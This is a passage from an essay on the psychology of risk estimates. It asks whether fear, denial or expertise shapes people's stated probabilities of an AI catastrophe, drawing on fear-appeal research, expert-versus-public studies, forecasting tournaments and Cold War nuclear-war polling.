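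The calmer person could be the one who is wrong. In the replication, participants rated their chances of bad events an average of 1.28 points lower than those of similar people. The correlation with fear implies that the difference was about 0.9 points for people one standard deviation more fearful than average and about 1.7 points for people one standard deviation less fearful. If everyone had judged accurately, the average difference should have been close to zero, unless a few people ran most of the risk. The more fearful participants were therefore probably closer to the truth as a group. That doesn't make them better judges, since anyone who rated every risk slightly higher would also have come closer. Calm people may likewise give low probabilities of an AI catastrophe because they have weighed the evidence well, have never paid the subject much attention, or find it too distressing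 to think about.

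## Can a low probability be a way of coping?

Defensive minimization means judging a threat to be small because the thought of it is distressing. If people do this with human extinction, fear may lower some people's stated probabilities and raise other people's. The two effects would partly cancel out in a survey, so fear could strongly influence the answers even if worry and stated probability were only weakly correlated.

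### Controlling the fear instead of the danger

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that a person makes after hearing a warning. The person first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. Someone who finds the danger trivial or irrelevant does nothing. Anyone who takes it seriously then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

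The greater a threat seems, the more strongly people react, but what they do depends on whether they think they can avert the harm. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If the threat seems greater than their ability to avert it, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, play down the danger, or reject the warning because they feel manipulated.

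Suppose a teacher reads that superintelligent AI may soon kill everyone, and finds the argument plausible. She thinks of writing to a politician but expects companies in other countries to build it anyway, so she sees a terrible threat and no way to reduce it. She might stop reading about AI, or decide that the companies are spreading fear to sell their products. Or she might tell herself that the chance can't really be more than one in a thousand.

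Not all of these reactions would lead someone to give a pollster a low number. If the teacher avoids the subject, she might write "50" because she has no idea. She might also play down the severity, by reflecting that everyone dies eventually, without changing her estimate of the probability. Timothy Gowers resisted thinking about extinction for fear of having to act, which is avoidance rather than a low estimate.

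*The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) tested Witte's model on Covid-19 and found mixed support. People who felt more able to protect themselves were less likely to avoid or dismiss warnings, as the model predicts. But more frightened people were no more likely to avoid or dismiss them, and on some measures they were less likely. Helplessness seems to have mattered, but the study gives little reason to think that people avoided or dismissed warnings to control their fear.

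### Coffee drinkers and breast cancer

Experiments on health warnings give better evidence that people resist bad news about themselves. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) describe several in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* In 1986 Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle invented an enzyme deficiency and led some people to believe they had it. Those people rated it as less serious than others did, though they may have inferred this from feeling well.

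In 1992 Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken gave women an article that linked caffeine to breast cancer. Coffee drinkers were less willing than the other women to accept the link and more critical of the evidence for it. They had thought about the article, but one-sidedly.

An earlier study by Ziva Kunda makes it less likely that coffee drinkers simply knew more about caffeine. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the link more than women who consumed little, but men, who were not at risk, showed no such difference.

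Sherman and colleagues then tried to remove the defensiveness. They gave the article to 60 female students at Stanford. Half filled in a questionnaire about the value they considered most important, such as religion or politics, and the other half about the value they had ranked last. Psychologists call the first exercise self-affirmation, and think it makes people secure enough to face bad news. Coffee drinkers who had done it accepted the article more readily and intended to cut down on caffeine. The exercise contained no information about caffeine and had not improved their mood, although they felt better about themselves.

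Sherman and colleagues think people in these studies were protecting their image of themselves as sensible and good. If so, defensiveness about AI should be most common among people who build it or have praised it in public. They have much more to defend than the teacher does, because a warning implies that they have done something wrong.

The article's claims were also false, as the researchers told the students afterwards, so the coffee drinkers who criticized it were closer to the truth than the women who believed it. People can have a defensive motive for doubting a warning and still be right to doubt it.

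### Numbness and optimism

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962, used the term "psychic numbing" for a reduced capacity to feel. Survivors recalled they had soon stopped feeling anything about the dead and injured around them, which helped them keep going. Lifton later extended the idea to people who live under the threat of nuclear war.

Paul Slovic has since used the same term for people's weak reactions to very large numbers of deaths. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a similar pattern among 1,794 people who read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised readers' concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than statistical ones.

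Numbing dulls feeling, so a numb person could put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and feel nothing. Numbing would lower people's estimates only if they based them on feeling, as the affect heuristic suggests. If they don't, numbing would help explain why some people give high probabilities but report little worry.

A third way people might underestimate danger is what the psychologist Neil Weinstein called unrealistic optimism. In 1980 he found that students, on average, thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to their peers. Because this is a comparison with other people, it can't apply directly to extinction, which would happen to everyone.

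Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argue that much of this optimism could be a statistical artefact. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future and compares their risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get cancer answer +3. The other 94% know they are safe, and answer at least −1. The average is

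0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

The group looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. The answers would balance only if those who will get cancer chose a number above +15, which the scale doesn't offer. Small samples make the problem worse, because they are more likely to include too few of the minority who will get cancer than too many. The same reasoning applies to people who know only a little about their own risk, such as whether cancer runs in the family.

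The artefact should make people look pessimistic about rare *good* events, because most people won't experience those either. Harris and colleagues found this pattern. The artefact may also explain part of the optimism in the replication by Lu, Efendic and Feldman, who used a similar scale. If so, their results are weaker evidence that calm people underestimate their risks.

Harris and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid the artefact. In one, about 200 people estimated the chance that a player would draw at least one red counter in a game. When a red counter would cost someone £5, the average estimate was 45.7%, compared with 37.2% when nothing was at stake. It made no difference whether participants stood to lose their own money or someone else's. A follow-up didn't reproduce the overall difference, but it found no optimism either. People in these games showed no sign of making a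 bad outcome seem less likely in order to feel better, but a £5 loss is too small for most people to need to cope with.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If frightened people often went into denial, such messages should often make them less willing to protect themselves.

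Messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would help, worked better than messages without this assurance, with an effect of 0.43 compared with 0.21. But the messages without it still worked, which contradicts the stronger claim that they do harm. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed this comparison. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem came closest to backfiring, but their effect of −0.11 was small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

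These results make widespread denial unlikely for ordinary health risks, but they are less informative about extinction. Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't analyse stated probabilities. People may also have known how to protect themselves even when the message didn't tell them, as a smoker already knows that it is possible to quit. The teacher who thinks nobody can stop AI is in a more hopeless position. And if most people respond well to a warning, the average effect can be positive even if a minority respond with denial.

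### Denial, disagreement and enthusiasm

Someone may put the chance of extinction at 0.1% because of an argument, such as that AI systems will depend on humans for electricity and chips for a long time. Or they may rate the risks of AI low because they like it, not because they are trying to escape distress. The number alone doesn't distinguish these people from someone in denial, but different reasons should change their minds.

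| Why the number is low | What should raise it |
|---|---|
| Argument | A good reply to the argument |
| Liking AI | Anything that makes the person like AI less, even if it is irrelevant to extinction |
| Defensive minimization | Anything that makes the danger easier to face, such as a believable plan to prevent it |

Asking people for their reasons is not enough to tell whether they are being defensive. Liberman and Chaiken's coffee drinkers had plenty of criticisms, and a distressed person may search harder than anyone for flaws in a warning. A better sign is a double standard, such as attacking the methods of an alarming study but accepting equally weak methods in a reassuring one. People who worry about AI can apply the same double standard in reverse.

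### A theory that explains every answer

People on both sides of the argument about AI use psychology to explain their opponents' views. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' reasoning about AI risk, found that six pessimistic speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. Two speakers attributed fear of AI to fiction and culture, and another attributed talk of extinction to male status anxiety.

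If a high number is a sign of panic and a low one is a sign of denial, no answer could count against the theory that feelings determine the numbers. An answer of "5%" could reflect mild panic or strong denial. The theory would also give everyone an excuse to ignore the other side's arguments.

Witte's model has this problem when people apply it after the fact. Witte suggests that people who live beside a nuclear reactor may control their fear by denying that an accident could happen, protesting angrily, or ignoring the reactor. *LMFAO! Humor as a response to fear* (2017) adds joking, which made up most of the fear-control responses in 14,281 tweets about an American anti-smoking campaign. Yet when householders assumed that their homes had less radon, a radioactive gas, than average, Witte concluded that they had never felt threatened. Playing down a danger can therefore count as either coping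 or indifference, so we need separate evidence of whether the person was afraid.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, also interprets disbelief as a defence. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes most people's first response as a mix of "ridicule, denial and disbelief", and says that fear often comes only after long thought. But if the fear comes later, the early disbelief can't be a way of controlling it.

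The theory becomes testable if it predicts who will give low numbers. Witte's model suggests that, among people who find a warning about AI frightening, those who believe nothing can be done should give *lower* probabilities of catastrophe than those who believe something can. People who don't find the warning frightening should not show this pattern.

If people play down a threat to cope with fear, which is called defensive minimization, those who think a catastrophe can't be prevented should give it a lower probability than those who think it can. Ordinary reasoning leads to the opposite prediction, because a danger that nobody can stop is more likely to happen. So does the idea that fear inflates estimates, since helplessness is frightening. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same alarming account of AI, then persuade a random half that a realistic plan exists to prevent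 the catastrophe. If the people not told of a plan gave higher numbers than the others, defensive minimization would not be the main influence on their answers. If they gave lower numbers, the result would be hard to explain any other way.

### What studies of AI have found

No published study appears to have directly tested whether people give low probabilities of an AI catastrophe in order to cope. The closest experiment is in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford. The 1,200 American participants read one of three articles about AI, or no such article. One article covered only the dangers, one was hopeful and emphasised efforts to reduce them, and one mixed the two. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated its likelihood within 5 and 10 years.

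The frightening article raised people's estimates the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk "extremely low", and the share who called it "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. If many readers had coped by playing down the danger, the article should have produced more of the lowest answers. But it didn't present the situation as hopeless, and people who already felt helpless may have reacted differently from the average. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which could reflect defensiveness or reasonable suspicion of a one-sided text. Roniger advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

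According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among the audience at the Harvard event also rose after they heard about the danger, from 50% to 70%. The people least familiar with the subject raised their estimates most, but anyone who copes by avoiding the subject probably did not attend.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that many people dismiss warnings of AI extinction to avoid thinking about their own death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme at mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. But people may believe a warning and still not join a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues also offer two explanations that don't involve fear: people underestimate exponential growth, and AI takeover is remote from anything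 they have experienced.

Some people may also give low numbers because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were the least concerned. Defensiveness could contribute to this if some experts avoided the subject because it upset them, but others may have been too busy to read about it or thought it too far-fetched.

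## Are experts' estimates less driven by feeling than the public's?

Psychologists long taught that experts judge a risk by the number of deaths they expect from it, while other people judge it largely by how much they dread it. The evidence for this contrast comes largely from one study with 15 experts. If the contrast does hold, an AI researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction is reporting an expectation, while a member of the public who gives the same figure might mostly be expressing worry.

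### Fifteen experts and thirty hazards

In a study Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 1985, Americans scored 30 activities and technologies, such as surgery, handguns and nuclear power, for the risk of dying from them. Participants gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report that the experts' scores correlated at 0.92 with the number of Americans each hazard kills in a year. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62 for students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a business club.

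Slovic and colleagues concluded that most experts, unlike lay people, take "risk" to mean something like yearly deaths. The two groups may differ only in how they understand the word. When the researchers asked directly how voluntary, controllable and severe the hazards were, experts and lay people gave similar answers. The experts apparently saw the same frightening qualities but didn't count them as part of risk. The lay groups might have come closer to the death rates if the researchers had told them to count deaths.

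Wright and colleagues also doubt that anyone could be an expert on hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. These experts didn't seem especially calm either. They rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any lay group did, perhaps partly because they used a much wider range of scores above the same minimum. In most later studies, experts saw less risk than the public.

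*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics known to affect judgements of risk. If most of the experts are highly educated men, for example, they may rate risks lower than the public does for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

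A later study found that life insurance underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living, had only a small advantage over students. Both groups ranked causes of death in roughly the right order and overestimated the probability of almost all of them. The underwriters were no better at estimating the probabilities directly, but they were better at judging how many times more deaths one cause produces than another.

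Wright and colleagues blame a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, give excellent probabilities. An underwriter may have to wait 20 years to find out that a customer was a bad risk, and trainees learn to agree with their seniors instead. Someone who forecasts human extinction gets no feedback, so an AI researcher may know a great deal about AI but have had no chance to learn how to turn that knowledge into a probability of extinction.

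### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists have more relevant knowledge than the 15 experts did, because they study the hazards they are asked about. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic that compared 170 American toxicologists with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The residents tended to regard chemicals as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose, and 40% of them said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals. The toxicologists paid much more attention to the dose. Knowledge could explain this difference, since toxicologists learn early in their training that any substance is poisonous in a large enough quantity.

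Knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the disagreements among toxicologists. Those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident than their colleagues that animal tests predict effects on humans, but tended to be less confident when a test showed that a chemical caused cancer. This looks like a defensive double standard for bad news. Alternatively, the industrial toxicologists may have been more persuaded by a technical objection to such tests, which is that laboratories often give animals far larger doses than people ever receive.

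*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed 312 members of the British Toxicology Society and again found that toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. Women were more likely than men to call a hazard a moderate or high risk for 27 of the 29 hazards, with the largest gaps for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* found that toxicologists' technical judgements were related to their employer, gender and general outlook on society.

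More than a quarter of the British toxicologists said they wouldn't drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at levels below regulatory concern. Some may have thought the regulators too lenient. Others may have known the dose was tiny but still felt much as anyone else would about drinking a carcinogen.

In these surveys, experts' judgements vary with things other than the evidence, but that doesn't show that fear is responsible. People who like chemicals may be more likely to take jobs in the chemical industry, and people who work there may come to think well of its products. Either would make attitude a more likely influence than fear, as Sjöberg argued about affect in general. The surveys also asked for ratings and opinions, so we can't use them to estimate how much a toxicologist's employer would change a stated probability.

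### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask for probabilities in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

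| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI specialists only) | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, six times for extinction and eight times for extinction caused by AI. Dread could produce this pattern if the experts felt more of it, because it would presumably affect estimates of the worst outcomes most. But these outcomes also have the least evidence, so people have to rely most on their general assumptions about how the world works.

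Individual estimates also varied much more than the medians did. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the tournament participants' estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding the highest and lowest 5%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If the experts' estimates were higher because they knew facts that the superforecasters lacked, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap. Feelings are harder to convey in a written argument, so we would expect the disagreement to persist if fear kept the experts' estimates high or calm kept the superforecasters'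 low. We would also expect it to persist if the groups trusted different kinds of argument. For example, experts might rely on reasoning about how advanced AI would behave, and superforecasters on how rarely predictions of doom come true.

### Similar medians, different reasons

The experts' 6% for human extinction is close to the 5% that college graduates gave when they answered in percentages. People can arrive at the same number in different ways, so the similarity doesn't show that experts are as frightened as everyone else and their expertise adds nothing, or that the public has a fairly sound view of the danger.

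Comparing the medians of experts and graduates can't tell us whether feeling affects experts' estimates less. The typical graduate might say 5% because the word "extinction" is frightening, but 1% when calm, while the typical expert reaches nearly the same 5% by weighing the arguments without any fear. Or fear might multiply everyone's estimate by five, which would also produce similar medians but distort both groups equally. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know whether the more worried people *within* each group give higher estimates.

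The percentage format may also have pulled both groups towards the same figure. The tournament's background material on AI may have been another anchor for the experts, since four of the seven earlier forecasts and surveys it listed gave 5%.

Baron and colleagues found that worry and stated probability were closely related in a sample that included many members of a professional society for risk analysis, so professional training doesn't seem to prevent this link.

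### Does familiarity bring knowledge or reveal concern?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

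Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, but the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also measured concern by asking people whether they agreed with various statements, and didn't ask for a probability or how they felt.

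The correlation might also arise because people who are already concerned learn the vocabulary. About ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This small group knows the terms and is very concerned, so it could account for part of the correlation by itself.

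The correlation in Field's survey doesn't show whether the people who know the most about AI safety are right, because familiarity with an idea can go with belief in it whether or not the idea is true. People who can explain how homeopaths dilute their remedies are probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, which doesn't work. Likewise, people who can explain how carbon dioxide traps heat are probably more likely to believe in global warming, which is real.

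Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. The passages included a vivid account of the near future, a leading AI researcher's summary of the case for concern, and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If familiarity with the arguments makes people concerned, the passages about risk should have had some effect. But five minutes of reading may be too little to change people's minds, and only 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

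*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at a Harvard event on AI and extinction, 60% of the people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their probability estimates after an hour of talk and discussion, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This suggests that hearing the arguments can raise people's estimates, although the main speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree.

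Before the talk, however, people who knew a lot about the subject gave about the same probabilities as people who knew little. This may not count against the idea that knowledge brings concern, because the audience had chosen to come. People who already knew the subject might attend out of professional interest, while most people who knew little would attend only if something had alarmed them. The newcomers who attended would then be more concerned than newcomers in general, which could hide a link between knowledge and concern in the wider population.

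Self-selection is probably strongest among people who make AI safety their career, since few people would spend their working lives on a danger they put at one in a million. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field who were attending a meeting about existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the survey pointed out that researchers who study AI's present harms would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

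People may join a field because of what they believe as well as because they are worried. One engineer might read the arguments, conclude that the chance of extinction is 20%, and change jobs to work on safety. Another, who can't stop thinking about the end of the world, might join for relief and find arguments for a high number afterwards. Both would answer "20%" in a survey of safety researchers. Either kind of self-selection would raise the field's median above that of equally well-informed people in general, but worry would be the reason only in the second case.

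Self-selection can also lower estimates. People who find AI exciting are more likely to spend years learning to build it than people who think it will kill everyone. A low median among machine learning researchers could therefore partly reflect who chose the profession, just as a high median among safety researchers could. Self-selection may also explain why the toxicologists in industry differed from their colleagues.

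### Three per cent name extinction

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that AI researchers are mostly concerned with more immediate problems than existential risk.

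Alignment or control came up in 4% of answers, and some of these people may have had extinction in mind. Karanam sorted the answers by hand and must have counted some under more than one topic, because the percentages add up to well over 100%. Existential risk and control together therefore make up at most 7.4% of answers.

This result and those of the AI Impacts surveys, where the median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, can both be true. Naming your greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misinformation, because it is happening now and extinction probably won't happen. If all 3,718 people had given extinction a 5% chance, 3.4% of them could still have named it as their greatest worry.

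The 3.4% makes one version of the substitution account harder to believe. If researchers typically gave 5% or 10% because extinction frightened them, we might expect them to mention it more often when asked about their worries. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had answered both questions. The 3.4% doesn't show that AI researchers think extinction is very unlikely, or even that they don't worry about it, since it may be second on many people's lists.

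### What a good forecasting record shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters, who earned the title by being accurate, did about as well as experts. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did worse than simply assuming that nothing would change.

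The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. On that and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

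On green technology, by contrast, the experts made the larger errors. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was about 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than the superforecasters did, and it turned out more expensive than either group expected. Fear can't explain why the experts were too optimistic about these technologies. They may expect faster change in the fields they study, whether the change is welcome or not, which could also raise their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.

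Superforecasters could hardly have earned their records if fear badly distorted their judgement in general, but most of the questions they have answered are not frightening. A person can calmly forecast a test score or the price of hydrogen and still react emotionally to a question about the death of everyone they know, either giving too high a number or refusing to take the idea seriously.

The superforecasters' records may also reflect a habit of expecting little change, which produces low numbers without any feeling. This habit works well on most short-range questions because things usually stay much as they are. It would also lead them to give a low probability of extinction, and it would mislead them if AI were about to change the world. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the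 record so far gives little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

### Optimists who expect more accidents

None of the expert panels published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded both how people feel about an AI catastrophe and how likely they think it is. A few come close by asking whether people expect AI to be good or bad.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. On the whole, experts thought the developments more likely than the public did, but less risky, more beneficial and more desirable.

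In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, too, experts and superforecasters were more optimistic about AI than the public but thought serious harm from it more likely. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. In the panel's next survey, a few weeks later, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%.

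The groups with the more favourable view of AI therefore gave the higher probabilities of serious harm. If liking AI were the main influence on these estimates, we would expect the reverse. Experts and superforecasters probably gave higher estimates because they expect AI to matter more. In 1900, someone who thought almost every family would own a car should have predicted more road deaths than someone who thought cars were a fad, and might well have liked cars more too.

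However, an event with 50 deaths is far less severe than extinction, and people can expect AI to be good for the country without feeling calm about it. The figures also describe whole groups. Experts as a group are more optimistic than the public, but the experts who feel most uneasy about AI may still give the highest probabilities of harm.

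## What do Cold War estimates of nuclear war show?

During the Cold War, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected a world war or a nuclear war, and politicians and intellectuals offered estimates. Researchers also asked people how worried they were. Most of the deadlines in those estimates have passed, so nuclear war is the best-documented earlier case of people estimating the odds of a catastrophe they feared.

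### Snow's certainty and Kennedy's odds

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the world had to choose between the risk of agreeing to restrict nuclear weapons and the certainty of what would happen without an agreement. The arms race would speed up, he said, more countries would join it, and within "at the most, ten years" some of the bombs would go off. He said he was making this prediction "as responsibly as I can". *Science* published the speech in January 1961 as "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science".

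Snow argued statistically that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. This is a good reason to expect an explosion eventually, but it doesn't support a figure of ten years. To be 95% sure of an explosion within a decade, Snow would have needed a yearly risk of about 26%.

Others shared Snow's premises, but he added the certainty and the deadline himself. Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* in the early 1960s that all sides agreed on the enormous potential danger of an unintended catastrophe. They quoted Snow's forecast that 12 countries would be able to make the material for bombs by 1965, and an expert forecast that China would probably test a bomb between late 1962 and early 1964. China tested one in October 1964.

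Snow made a similar forecast about famine, according to Time's *A State of Siege* (1968). He said he had been "nearer to despair" in 1968 than ever before, and that many millions of people were going to starve, "perhaps in ten years". His despair may have shaped the forecast or resulted from it. Or he may have spoken of disaster as certain, and about a decade away, simply to get his audience to act.

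The other famous estimate concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, reported in his 1965 biography *Kennedy* that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one out of three and even". The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes nearly identical odds to historians judging in hindsight, but it may be repeating Kennedy's own figure without naming him as the source.

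Kennedy gave these odds after the crisis had ended well, when a higher figure made the achievement look greater. Sorensen had a similar motive. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan 2023) lists Sorensen's book among the pro-Kennedy insider accounts that dominated early writing on the crisis. The odds were also for war, which might not have become nuclear.

### Concern and expectation in the polls

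From 1950 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they thought another world war was likely within five years. In March 1951, during the Korean War, 76% said yes. The share had fallen to 19% by August 1959 but was back up to 53% in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reprints the series from his 1988 article "Nuclear Anxiety". He describes the 76% as "fearing" a war and the 19% as "expecting" one, although both groups had answered yes to practically the same question. The question was about expectation, so the answers don't measure how anxious anyone was.

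Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country provides a rough measure of concern. The table compares the share of answers that mentioned foreign affairs with the share of people who thought a world war likely.

| Date of the war question | World war likely within five years | Foreign affairs as the top problem (nearest poll) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 32% | 42% (February 1961) |
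| May 1961 | 44% | 47% (May 1961) |
| September 1961 | 53% | 63% (July 1961) |
| April 1963 | 24% | 61% (December 1962) |
| June 1965 | 34% | 56% (July 1965) |

Worry and expectation rose together in 1961 but diverged after the missile crisis. Foreign affairs reached 72% of answers in November 1962, and Smith reports that concern about Cuba stayed above 20% until March 1963. Yet in April only 24% thought a world war likely within five years, and 5% within one year, the lowest figure Gallup recorded in the 1950s and 1960s. People could be preoccupied with Cuba and still think the danger of world war had passed.

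No national poll measured expectations of war in the worst week of the Cuban missile crisis. The closest evidence comes from two Illinois communities, where the National Opinion Research Center interviewed people in the spring of 1962 and interviewed 547 of them again between 27 October and 4 November (Caplovitz 1963, in *In the Shadows of the Bomb*). Smith reports that the share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week rose from 27% to 65%. But only 38% expected a war within the next few years, and more people thought the Cuban situation had made war less likely (45%) than more likely (28%). Most of the interview period fell after the settlement of 28 October, so some of these people were probably expressing relief.

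They were also less frightened than popular memories of the crisis suggest. Their average score for negative feelings was 5.8, compared with 5.7 in the spring, and fewer of them had been thinking about death.

Expectation could also rise while interest in nuclear weapons was low. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes 1963 to 1980 as a time of public apathy about the bomb. But in March 1966, as the Vietnam War grew, 21% of Americans thought a world war likely within a year, about as many as in 1952. The rise from 5% in 1963 is partly due to a change in method, because in 1963 Gallup asked the one-year question only of people who expected a war within five years.

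In the early 1980s, concern and expectation were both high. Moore reports in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* that 48% of Americans in April 1982 thought the United States was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years. The figure fell to 28% around 1990, as the Cold War ended, but had risen to 37% by 1998.

All these figures are shares of people who chose a particular answer, and such shares can exaggerate a change of opinion. If many people put the chance of war at about 50%, a small piece of bad news could move them all from "unlikely" to "likely". The big swings of 1959 to 1961 therefore aren't good evidence of panic.

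### One chance in three, and little worry

Some psychologists asked people directly for the odds of nuclear war. Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, while people in Chicago put it at one in two. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske points out that, taken together, these answers mean people thought they had roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

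People did not seem very upset about the prospect of nuclear war. When researchers asked what emotions it brought to mind, people mentioned fear and worry, but most seldom thought about it and did nothing about it. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has a one in three chance of dying from it but rarely worries and carries on with her life. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, published the following year, Fiske again contrasts people's horrific beliefs with their weak emotional response.

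Some observers attribute the calm to psychic numbing. Fiske prefers the simpler explanation that most people believed they could do nothing to prevent a war and so had little reason to dwell on it. She also warns that worried researchers may assume that everyone else is hiding the same worry.

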